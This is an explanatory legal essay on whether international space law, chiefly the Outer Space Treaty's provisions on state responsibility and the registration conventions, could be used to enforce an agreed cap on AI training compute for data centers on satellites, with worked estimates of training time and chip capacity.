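# Could space law carry a limit on AI training into orbit? State responsibility and the registration of satellites

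## What a compute cap is and why data centers in orbit raise a question of jurisdiction

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed such limits to slow or stop the development of AI systems they consider too dangerous to build. A cap in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, so many of the proposals depend on a cap agreement, in which states agree internationally to enforce the cap. On land, it is fairly clear which state must enforce it, because a data center is subject to the law of the country where it is located. Several companies now plan to put data centers on satellites, which orbit outside any country's territory.

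### Training, inference and FLOP

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In training, a computer finds good values for the weights by running huge amounts of text or other data through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question.

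A single training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but the answers add up. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI computing already goes to inference; Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90 percent of its own workload. A compute cap limits only training, so a satellite full of AI chips could answer users' questions at full speed for years without coming near the cap. Because the same chips could train a new model instead, enforcing a cap requires finding out what the chips are doing as well as counting them.

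Sastry and colleagues give a practical reason for limiting training but not use. One copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, and anyone who obtains the weights, by download or theft, can run more copies in places no regulator can see. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips working together, so it is easier to find and stop.

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute cap is a limit on the total number of FLOP used in training. The strict limits in published proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total amount of work.

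Chips differ in speed, so analysts express chip capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The H100 is widely used for AI training. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion, twice the ordinary peak, because that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's cumulative AI chip capacity is more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

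### How long a run takes

Suppose a cap stood at 10²⁴ FLOP. The number is only an illustration, and a low one: Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as much. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, where "useful" means the operations that the training calculation itself needs. Then:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

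2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip running for one day, so 1,000 chips would reach the cap in about 29 days. A group of 10,000 would reach it in about three days if its chips ran as efficiently.

The assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about 40 percent of an H100's peak. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for data from one another. The assumption comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 380 to 430 trillion useful FLOP per second per H100, on as many as 16,384 chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to this kind of calculation, gives 30 to 50 percent of peak as the usual range for large runs. The 1,000 chips would need 39 days at 30 percent and 23 days at 50 percent. Smaller runs can do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 percent in training runs on H100s, which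 would reduce the time to 21 days.

The example also assumes that all the chips run without a break, and it ignores failed attempts and preliminary experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer B300 chips ran at 21 percent of their peak speed during steady training, and at 18 percent when the average includes the slow minutes after each restart. But a B300 has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, so even 18 percent is about 405 trillion, almost exactly the speed in the example. Measured by peak speed, the same chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. A count in H100-equivalents therefore measures a data center's maximum speed, which can be far above the speed of an actual run.

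Power is the other relevant quantity for a satellite. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's guide multiplies chip power by about 1.8 to cover the rest of the server. A thousand H100s would therefore need about 1.3 megawatts, not counting cooling.

### Why regulators look at compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest of these to govern, largely because a chip is a physical object. Data and algorithms can spread at almost no cost once published. A chip is in one place, and only one user can occupy it at a time. Whoever holds it can refuse access or switch it off. Its speed is known, so a regulator who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can use the calculation above to estimate the size of a run.

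Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and a data center that size needs a big building, cooling equipment, permits and a grid connection. Few companies can make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

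The same paper also lists weaknesses. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Algorithms improve, so a model trained at a fixed cap in five years may be much more capable than one trained at the same cap today, and some specialized models could be dangerous at a small fraction of the cap. Developers might also learn to spread a run over many small sites. Moving the chips into orbit does not change these objections much, but it does change two of the advantages. A satellite needs no grid connection or building permit that could reveal it, although it does need a rocket launch, which is hard to conceal. Nobody can walk up to a satellite and unplug it, so control lies with whoever can send it commands by radio.

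### Territory, nationality and registration

A treaty binds the states that join it but usually doesn't bind companies directly, so each state has to pass its own law and apply it to the companies within its reach. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to forbid training above the limit by "any entity within its jurisdiction". How far that ban extends depends on what "jurisdiction" covers.

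Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, things and events. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by European and Chinese lawyers, divides it into two parts. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make binding rules, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel people to obey them through police, prosecutors and courts. A state can make rules that apply well beyond its borders, but it normally cannot enforce them in another state without that state's consent.

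To make rules for conduct abroad, a state needs some recognized connection to it. Three matter most here:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders, whoever does it.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, noted in a 2006 paper on extraterritorial jurisdiction that this covers corporations as well as people.
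- **Registration.** A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly, and under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea that state has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with few exceptions. Aircraft also take their nationality from registration, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 ties jurisdiction over a spacecraft to a state's register.

One statute can use all three. Tanzania's cybercrime law applies to offences committed in Tanzania, on ships and aircraft registered there, or by Tanzanian nationals, as quoted in a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

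States sometimes claim jurisdiction on other grounds, such as a threat to their vital interests or a substantial effect on their territory. A government alarmed by a training run in orbit might well try one of these. Lawyers dispute how far these grounds extend, and at most they would give the government a right to make a rule, without the power to enforce it on the satellite.

The classic case on the difference between making and enforcing rules is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey in 1927. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it, but that within its own territory it has wide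 freedom to judge acts that took place elsewhere. Van Benthem and colleagues note that this freedom has since narrowed, and that states now have to point to a connection of the kind listed above. The restriction on exercising power on another state's territory still stands. In practice, Turkey could prosecute the officer because he had come ashore.

For a data center on land, these bases often overlap. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value. If an American company runs a data center in Kenya, Kenya can regulate it because it is on Kenyan soil, and the United States can regulate it because the operator is American. But Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim over a data center is not the same as control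 of it. Only Kenya has the right to send in inspectors or cut off the electricity. The United States can give orders to the head office and fine the company at home, which may be enough, but its officials cannot enter the building without Kenya's consent.

### What changes in orbit

If that data center were on a satellite, Kenya would no longer have territorial authority over it. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, provides that outer space "is not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Although a company can own its satellite, no state can own the orbit, however long its satellites have been there, and a state does not acquire territorial authority over a satellite because it passes overhead. Similarly,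 Article 89 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea bars states from subjecting any part of the high seas to their sovereignty.

Because a data center in orbit is on no state's territory, no host state can inspect the machines, and none has a duty under a cap agreement simply because they are on its soil. The Outer Space Treaty still applies. Article III requires states to follow international law in space, Article VI makes them responsible for what their companies do there, and Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control with the state that has the satellite on its register. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026), a note for operators of orbital data centers, therefore takes the state of registry as its starting point and warns that other states may make competing claims.

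Territory also keeps some importance because the operator's offices, bank accounts, engineers and antennas are all in one country or another. A state that has any of these within its borders can enforce a rule against them, much as Turkey could once the *Lotus* was in port. Whether the state has a right or a duty to make the rule is a separate question.

A company incorporated in one state could operate a satellite that is registered in a second, was launched on a rocket from a third, and receives the company's commands from an antenna in a fourth. Suppose the satellite carries enough chips to exceed the cap in a month, and only the first and fourth states have joined the cap agreement. Which of the four states would have to stop the training run, under what rule, and which could actually stop it?

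## How states came to answer for private activity in space, 1957 to 1967

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states answer to one another for what private companies do in space. This is unusual in international law, where a government normally answers for its own officials and agencies, and for a private company only when it directed or controlled what the company did. Article VI grew out of a disagreement between the Soviet Union and the United States over whether companies should operate in space at all.

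### The Soviet-American compromise

No treaty dealt with space when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The UN General Assembly set up a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in December 1958 and a permanent one a year later. In 1961 the Assembly commended a few principles to states, including that international law applies in space and that all states are free to explore and use it (Dembling and Arons, 1967, *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*). None of these principles dealt with companies.

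The committee's legal sub-committee first met in Geneva in the early summer of 1962. According to Kolosov's *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997), on 6 June the Soviet Union became the first state to give it a draft declaration of principles. The draft's seventh principle reserved space activity of any kind "solely and exclusively" to states. The American proposals, reprinted with the Soviet draft in the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962), covered only the return of astronauts and spacecraft and liability for accidents. The delegates had agreed to work without voting, so neither superpower could outvote the other, and the session ended without agreement on any proposal.

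Von der Dunk's *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011) traces the Soviet position to communist ideology and the strategic importance of space. The United States presented itself as the champion of private enterprise and did not want to shut companies out, but it did not expect them in orbit soon, because the technology was costly and risky and the only obvious uses were military and scientific. On 31 August 1962 it enacted the Communications Satellite Act, which set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a monopoly under government regulation. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) records that the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration to the full committee ten days later. The draft would have barred Comsat from operating a satellite, because Comsat was not a government agency.

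The two sides settled on what von der Dunk calls "private activity but public responsibility". The Soviet Union dropped its proposed ban on condition that a state would answer for anyone active in space. The United States accepted that companies would have no international legal standing of their own, since they could still operate under a state's responsibility. The General Assembly unanimously adopted the compromise on 13 December 1963 as the fifth principle of its Declaration of Legal Principles.

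The declaration was not a treaty, although Dembling and Arons, two NASA lawyers, regarded it as evidence of customary law, the rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as binding. Negotiations on a treaty began in July 1966 with one draft from each superpower. The Soviet draft repeated the declaration's fifth principle, which had no equivalent in the American draft. The American delegate readily accepted the Soviet text after one change, from "nongovernmental bodies corporate" to "nongovernmental entities", and debate on the sentences about companies ended.

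The delegates argued longer about international organizations, and about whether a country that hosted one state's tracking station had to let other states build them too, than about private companies. The dispute over tracking stations, unlike Article VI, put the whole treaty at risk. A working group accepted the text of Article VI on 1 August 1966. States signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and it came into force that October. Because the delegates had said so little about private companies in 1966, later lawyers had to work out most of what Article VI means from its wording.

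### What Article VI requires

The first of Article VI's three sentences provides that states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them on (text published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs). Responsibility means that the state must answer to other states when the conduct breaks an international rule. Article VII deals separately with liability, the duty to pay for damage that a space object causes. A company could break a rule without damaging anything, for instance by training a forbidden AI model. Its state could then be responsible under Article VI but owe nothing under Article VII.

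The same sentence makes states responsible for assuring that national activities conform to "the provisions set forth in the present Treaty". The Outer Space Treaty has no provision on computing, but Article III requires states to follow international law in space, and that might include an agreement limiting AI training.

Article VI covers activities "in outer space", a phrase that could be hard to apply to a satellite that takes its instructions from the ground. Long (2020), in *Terrestrial Cyber Activity of Non-Governmental Actors and State Responsibility*, considers the question fairly straightforward when the satellite itself does the computing, but less clear when someone on Earth uses a computer to affect something in space.

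The next sentence requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for the activities of non-governmental entities. Because the supervision must continue after launch, a state that licensed a satellite and then ignored it would not meet this duty.

Under the last sentence, when an international organization operates in space, both the organization and those of its member states that have joined the treaty are responsible for compliance. Dembling and Arons took this to mean that member states must use their best efforts to make the organization comply, and might have to leave it if they could not.

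### Which activities are "national"

The treaty does not define "national activities", and lawyers and governments have read the phrase in several ways.

One reading covers the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Its best support is Article IX, which requires a state to consult others before an activity "planned by it or its nationals" that might cause harmful interference. The United Kingdom's first space law, passed in 1986, took this approach, and Luxembourg's 2017 law on space resources still does. However, a company's nationality can be uncertain. Von der Dunk notes that lawyers might judge it by the place of incorporation, the headquarters, the main place of business or even the shareholders.

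Territory is another possible test. People on the ground still direct almost everything that happens in orbit, and the state where they work has police and courts to enforce its rules. American communications law, for example, requires a licence only for activities conducted from American territory. But a company could escape a purely territorial rule by moving its control room abroad.

Some lawyers prefer to read Article VI to match Article VII, so that a state is responsible for a satellite's activities if it is one of the launching states, which are liable for damage the satellite causes. Belgium and the Netherlands based their laws mainly on this idea. One advantage is that the state that must pay for an accident also has to supervise the operator. Von der Dunk objects that responsibility concerns activities and liability concerns objects, and asks why the drafters would have used two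 different terms if they meant the same states. He gives the example of a company that buys a satellite already in orbit. If the company's state took no part in the launch, then on this reading it would not be responsible for anything the company did with the satellite.

On the most widely held reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state answers for every activity over which it has jurisdiction, through territory, nationality or registration. Bin Cheng, an influential writer on space law, argued that states should answer for whatever they have the legal power to control, unless another state has a stronger claim. The Moon Agreement of 1979 supports this view, because its version of Article VI refers to non-governmental entities "under their jurisdiction", but few states have joined the agreement.

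National laws are better evidence than scholars' opinions, because what states do when they apply a treaty counts towards its interpretation. Von der Dunk (2019), in *Scoping National Space Law*, surveyed the laws of 28 states and found that the large majority claimed authority over both space activities carried out from their territory and those carried out by their nationals. He concludes that the jurisdiction reading is now correct. A 2013 General Assembly resolution recommends the same scope for national laws.

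A much narrower reading confines "national activities" to a state's own activities, including those a company carries out under its control. Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat who has led his country's delegation to the UN's legal sub-committee on space, defended this reading in a 2010 book. *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) summarizes his argument. Article II bars "national appropriation" of space, and "national" there refers to acts of the state, so it should mean the same in Article VI. Schmeichel also relies on Article IX, which supporters of the nationality reading cite too. He argues that its words "it or its nationals" show that the drafters distinguished a state's own activities from those of its nationals, and could have mentioned nationals in Article VI if they had wanted to. Edward Frankle, a NASA lawyer, similarly thought a state should be responsible only where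 it had actual control.

The choice matters in the earlier example, where the company's incorporation, the satellite's registration, the launch and the antenna each involve a different state.

| Reading of "national activities" | States responsible for what the satellite does |
|---|---|
| Activities of nationals | The state of incorporation |
| Activities from a state's territory | The state with the antenna, and any state where the company's controllers work |
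| Activities linked to a launch | The state of launch and the state of registry, which must itself be a launching state |
| Activities under a state's jurisdiction | The states of incorporation and registry, and the state with the antenna |
| The state's own activities | None, unless a state controls what the company does |

### The "appropriate" state

Even if several states are responsible for the same satellite, Article VI assigns authorization and supervision to "the appropriate State Party", in the singular. The 1963 declaration had given the task to "the State concerned", which fairly clearly meant a state responsible for the activity. No one seems to have paid much attention to the change at the time. Dembling and Arons still wrote "the State concerned" when they summarized the finished treaty.

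Von der Dunk lists three candidates that other lawyers have proposed for the supervising state. The first is the launching state, which has an interest in supervising because it may have to pay for damage. The second is the state from whose territory the company mainly operates, which can most easily send inspectors to the control room. The third is the state most closely involved in the activity, but this leaves open how to measure involvement.

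Von der Dunk's solution separates responsibility from the duty to supervise. Several states may be responsible, but at least one must license and supervise the company, and the others may do so too. Every state that has passed a licensing law has treated itself as an appropriate state. The 2013 resolution advises a state to consider holding back if another is already exercising jurisdiction, to spare the operator duplicate requirements. That advice works when the other state regulates carefully, but if the other state is lax, each government can leave supervision to the other and neither may look closely at the satellite.

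### Whether a company's act counts as the state's own

Lawyers also disagree about how far a state's responsibility extends. Some treat the company's conduct as the state's own, while others hold the state responsible only for its own failure to authorize and supervise the company properly.

The International Law Commission set out the ordinary rules of state responsibility in articles it completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own. Article 4 covers the conduct of the state's organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and Article 5 adds bodies that exercise governmental authority under the state's law. Article 8 covers private persons who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control,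 and Article 11 covers conduct that the state later adopts as its own. A company does not fit any of these descriptions merely because it holds a government licence.

A state can still breach its own duties when private people act. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that Iran had violated its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the Iranian state when Iran's leaders endorsed it. Duties of protection like this one require due diligence, so a government that has taken reasonable care is not in breach even if the harm occurs.

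Under Article 55 of the Commission's articles, a special rule can displace the general ones. Cheng held that Article VI is such a rule and called it "almost revolutionary". O'Donnell (2023), in a Lund University thesis, also describes it as a departure from the usual rules of attribution. Stotler finds three arguments in Cheng's work. First, Article VI makes states responsible for national activities *and* for assuring that these conform to the treaty. A duty to assure or ensure, which many treaties contain, normally requires only due diligence, so the words before the "and" must add something. Second, if "national activities" meant only the state's own, the mention of non-governmental entities would be unnecessary, since ordinary law already makes a state answer for companies it controls. Third, Cheng relied on the deadlock of the early 1960s and the compromise that ended it.

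Schmeichel's reply starts with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives priority to the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in their context. He argues that a treaty of broad principles is an unlikely place for a dramatic exception to general law. The delegates of 1966 hardly discussed the sentence, which would be odd if they thought they were making such an exception. He adds that the general rules are well suited to deciding which private acts a state should answer for.

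Cheng's reading of the text is the more convincing one, because the sentence that creates responsibility covers government agencies and non-governmental entities without distinguishing between them. His historical argument is weaker. The Soviet Union wanted a state to answer for every private activity, but a strict duty to license and supervise could also have met that demand. A clause can also serve a purpose when it repeats customary law, especially in 1966, 35 years before the Commission adopted its articles.

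State practice is also weaker evidence about attribution than about the meaning of "national activities". A licensing law shows that a government accepts a duty to supervise the companies the law covers, but not that it accepts every violation by those companies as its own. Many governments would want licences anyway because they may have to pay for accidents. Most scholars nevertheless agree with Cheng.

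His reading has consequences outside space law, so Stotler suggests that states should think again. Under the law of neutrality, a company can usually sell services to a country at war without ending its home state's neutrality. But Gutzman argues in a 2019 article that a company selling satellite services might put its state at risk of becoming a party to the war. Stotler also cites Melissa Durkee's theory that if private conduct in space counts as the state's, it may also count as state practice and so help make customary law. But governments that expect to answer for a company's conduct have more reason to supervise it carefully. They may also hesitate to approve new kinds of activity, as a legal adviser to the US State Department suggested in 2016.

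### A company that secretly breaks its licence

Suppose a state licenses a company to run an orbital data center for inference only, but the company secretly trains a model on 1,000 of its chips and exceeds a compute cap after 29 days. Suppose also that the state would have broken a cap agreement if it had trained the model itself.

On Cheng's reading, the state is in breach as soon as the run passes the cap, even if the licence prohibited the run or the company deceived the inspectors. Setsuko Aoki, in an introduction to authorization for the International Institute of Space Law, similarly holds that the company's national state is responsible for an internationally wrongful act whatever its own space law provides. Under the Commission's articles, a responsible state must end a continuing breach and repair the injury. Here the state would have to stop the run, and it might have to destroy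 the trained weights as part of the repair.

On Schmeichel's reading, the training run is not the state's act, because a licence is a permission and the company broke the terms of this one. The state is in breach only if it authorized or supervised the company inadequately, for example if officials never asked for records of how the company used its chips. If officials took every reasonable step and the company still deceived them, the state has broken no international rule, even though the forbidden model now exists.

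The readings also require different evidence. Under Cheng's reading, a complaining government would need to prove that the run took place and that the activity was "national" to the other state. Under Schmeichel's, it would also need evidence of what the regulator had done, most of which would be in the regulator's own files. The difference shrinks once the supervising state discovers the run. If that state let the run continue, it would violate its duty of supervision on either reading, and if it openly endorsed the run, the run would become its own act under the ordinary rules.

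### How much supervision the treaty requires

Article VI does not specify how a state must supervise. The treaty prescribes no form of licence, no reports or inspections, and no penalties. It also sets no standard of care, so in the example above a state and its critics could disagree about whether asking for chip records was necessary.

Dembling and Arons thought in 1967 that Article VI required "a certain minimum of licensing" and some enforcement of government rules. In their view, it prohibited purely private, unregulated activity in space, even if private activity became common. Their example of a supervised company was Comsat, which federal agencies regulated under federal statutes. Von der Dunk's 2019 survey accepts that states can supervise without a space statute, though he considers legislation the most thorough method. He treats supervision as an extension of authorization, because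 national laws supervise the same activities that they license. The licence therefore largely determines what a regulator checks after launch. A state whose licences cover orbits, radio frequencies and debris could supervise a satellite for years without checking what its chips were computing.

Other states have few ways to check. Article XII of the treaty opens stations and equipment to visitors from other parties, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not on satellites orbiting the Earth. Under Article XI, states agree to publish information about their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and the Soviet delegation in 1966 regarded even that as voluntary. Article IX allows a state to request consultations if it has reason to believe that another state's activity would cause potentially harmful interference with peaceful activities in space, but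 a secret training run would probably not interfere with anyone's satellite. The treaty creates no inspectorate or court, so a government that suspected such a run would have to ask the supervising state about it, and Article VI does not oblige that state to hand over its records.

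## How registration gives a state jurisdiction over a satellite, 1961 to 1976

Between 1961 and 1976, states built up a system of registers that helps a government find out which state to ask about a satellite. Registration also affects who has authority over a satellite in orbit.

### The first register

On 20 December 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1721 B. It called on states that launched objects into orbit or beyond to report them promptly to the UN's space committee, and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of the reports. The resolution was only a recommendation. It did not list what a report should contain, and it gave the reporting state no authority over the satellite.

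Some states still report under the 1961 resolution. The United Nations report on the 2025 session of the legal sub-committee on space mentions registrations under both the resolution and the later Registration Convention. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs lists Croatia, which has not joined the convention, under the resolution in its *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026).

### Launching states and states of registry

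The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 attached legal consequences to launching a satellite and to registering it. Article VII makes certain states liable for damage that a space object causes to another party to the treaty or to its people and companies. Later treaties call them launching states. A state can become one in four ways:

- it launches the object;
- it procures the launch, which means roughly that it arranges for someone else to carry it out;
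- the launch takes place from its territory;
- the launch takes place from its facility, which could be a platform at sea.

Several states can be launching states for the same satellite, including a state that only hosts the launch site.

The treaty does not define "procures". A government that buys a launch for its own satellite clearly procures it, but whether a state procures a launch that one of its companies buys is less clear. Article VI makes states responsible for private activity, which supports a broad reading. A narrow reading would also leave the state with the launch site solely liable for damage caused by many private satellites. But Article VI mentions non-governmental entities and Article VII does not, so the drafters may have meant only launches that governments order.

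Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that has an object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object" while it is in space. The registry is the state's own, not the one at the United Nations. The article neither requires registration nor specifies which state may register an object. The Registration Convention later added those rules.

### The Liability Convention

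The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, in force since September 1972, set up a system for claims based on Article VII. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable, so the victim's state does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If it damages another state's space object in orbit, the launching state is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible.

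States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable, so the injured state can demand full compensation from any of them. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the others, and the launching states may agree in advance how to divide the cost. A state whose territory or facility is used for the launch always counts as a participant.

Only states can bring claims under the convention, and they must do so through diplomatic channels. If negotiations last more than a year, either side can have a three-member Claims Commission set up. Its award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects* records declarations by ten states that they will accept such awards as binding, nearly all of them only in disputes with states that have declared the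 same. The ten include Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand, but not the United States, Russia or China.

The only claim so far followed the crash of Kosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, in northern Canada in 1978. Canada and the Soviet Union settled it by negotiation.

### Could harm from an AI model count as damage?

The convention defines damage as "loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health", together with loss of property or damage to it. The property may belong to a state, a person, a company or an intergovernmental organization.

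Many harms that people fear from AI would fall outside this definition of damage, such as a model helping to rig an election or putting people out of work. The convention's drafters had physical damage in mind, and the convention does not deal with purely economic loss. Lupi and de Sá e Frade expect orbital data centers to cause mainly data breaches, interruptions of service and loss of stored data, so they advise operators to cover these risks through contracts and insurance.

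Other harms would fit the definition, but the damage must also be "caused by" the space object. Suppose a company trains a model on a satellite and downloads the weights, and a criminal then uses a copy on Earth to help make a pathogen that kills people in another country. The deaths are damage, and the chips count as part of the space object because the convention includes component parts. But the criminal's copy was never in space, and several people made their own decisions between the training run and the deaths. If this were enough, a launching state would also have to pay, even without fault, whenever someone used a satellite photograph to plan a crime, which the states that accepted absolute liability in 1972 are unlikely to have intended.

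A claim would be stronger if the model ran on the satellite and did the harm from there, for example by sending radio commands that wrecked machinery in a power station. The convention does not require that a piece of the satellite hit anything. A launching state could still argue that the model caused the damage and the satellite only housed it, an argument that no claim has tested.

The convention does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals, or to foreigners taking part in the satellite's operation. If the United States were a launching state, American victims would have to rely on other law.

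A cap agreement could deprive a launching state of one defence. The state can normally reduce what it owes by proving that the claimant's side was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage, but not if the damage results from activities the state conducted in breach of international law. A training run that broke a cap agreement might count as such an activity, although this would depend on whether a company's run is the state's own act, which Cheng and Schmeichel disagree about.

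Because a forbidden training run need not damage anything, the Liability Convention could at most help with compensation after a disaster.

### The Registration Convention

The General Assembly adopted the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space on 12 November 1974 and opened it for signature on 14 January 1975. It needed five ratifications to come into force. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*, France, Bulgaria, Sweden and Canada ratified first. The United States followed on 15 September 1976, and the convention came into force that day.

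Article II requires a launching state to enter each object that goes into Earth orbit or beyond in a national register, and to tell the UN that it has set up the register. The convention defines the state of registry as "a launching State", so no other state can register the object. By contrast, a state can register a ship that it had no part in building or launching. Because of the restriction in space law, the state that controls a satellite is also one of the states that must pay for the damage it causes. However, a government that wants to register a satellite may be able to qualify as a launching state by procuring the launch.

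If a satellite has several launching states, they must jointly decide which one will register it. The convention has no deadline for this decision and no way to break a deadlock. If each state leaves the task to another, the satellite may end up on no register, and then Article VIII gives no state jurisdiction over it.

The launching states may also agree separately on jurisdiction and control. For example, the state with the launch site could register a satellite and agree that another launching state will license and direct the operator. Such an agreement binds only the states that make it. They don't have to report it to the UN, so an outside government that consulted the public register might approach the wrong state first.

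### What states report to the United Nations

Article IV of the Registration Convention lists what the state of registry must report to the UN Secretary-General about each object:

- the name of the launching state or states;
- a designator or registration number;
- the date and place of the launch;
- the basic orbit, described by the nodal period (the time between two northward crossings of the equator), the inclination (the tilt of the orbit against the equator), and the highest and lowest points;
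- the object's general function.

The Secretary-General enters the information a state provides in a public register. This information helps identify a satellite but reveals little about what the satellite can compute. A state could truthfully give the general function of an orbital data center as "data processing". It does not have to report the number or type of chips, the power supply, or the name of the company that owns or operates the satellite.

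The report is due only "as soon as practicable". In the first section's example, 1,000 chips reached a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. If the state of registry took two months to report the launch, the run could be over before the satellite appeared in the UN's register. A later change of use would not require a new report. An operator could use the satellite to answer users' questions for three years and then switch to training, and the state would only have to report again once the satellite was no longer in orbit.

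States can record and report more than the convention requires. Article II leaves the contents of each national register to the state that keeps it, so members of a cap agreement could require operators to enter chip counts and power ratings there without amending the convention. Article IV also allows a state to send the UN additional information. In 2007 the General Assembly recommended that states report more about a satellite's function and about changes in its status, but the recommendation is not binding.

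According to the United Nations report on the 2025 session, the Office for Outer Space Affairs was developing an online portal for registrations, and a working group was drafting a voluntary template for the information that states give under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty. One delegation suggested using Article XI to share information before a launch, which would avoid the problem of late registration.

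Article VI of the Registration Convention lets a state ask others, especially those with tracking equipment, to help identify an object that has caused damage or "may be of a hazardous or deleterious nature". A government might try to describe a suspected training satellite as hazardous. But tracking could at best identify the satellite, not show what its chips were doing.

### What jurisdiction and control mean

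The Outer Space Treaty does not define "jurisdiction and control". Jurisdiction lets the state of registry apply its law to the satellite and enforce it. According to Lupi and de Sá e Frade, registration decides the first layer of rules on licensing, supervision, data protection, cybersecurity and sanctions. Control is best understood as the authority to direct what happens to the satellite. A state of registry that had joined an agreement to cap AI training could therefore ban large training runs on board and order the operator to stop one.

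The state of registry may have the authority to give an order but lack the technical means to carry it out. If the operator's engineers and antennas are abroad, it may need another government's help. It could reduce this problem by refusing to register a satellite unless the operator gave the state a way to shut down the chips.

Registration also applies to each object separately. An orbital data center might consist of 100 linked satellites, 60 on one state's register and 40 on another's. Neither state would have jurisdiction over the whole group under Article VIII, although either could disrupt a training run that needed all the satellites.

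### Other states' jurisdiction

Article VIII leaves other states' jurisdiction over their own nationals intact. It omits the word "exclusive", which the law of the sea uses for jurisdiction over ships on the high seas. Article VI also supports this reading. It may require a company's home state to authorize and supervise the company even if another state has registered the satellite, and the home state could hardly do that without authority over the company. The home state can therefore order the company to stop a training run.

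This leaves room for conflicting orders. If the home state banned a run that the state of registry only allowed, the company could obey both by not training. The orders would conflict if the state of registry required the company to keep the satellite working, perhaps because its ministries used it. The treaty has no rule for which order comes first. The state of registry has the better claim to control the satellite itself, but the company would probably obey whichever government had more power over its staff and bank accounts.

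Other governments can also make rules for what reaches their markets. Lupi and de Sá e Frade discuss a satellite registered outside the European Union that processes EU residents' personal data. The operator might have to treat this processing as an international transfer under EU data protection law. The draft EU Space Act they describe would go further, allowing certain providers to supply space-based data in the EU only if it came from satellites in the Union's registry.

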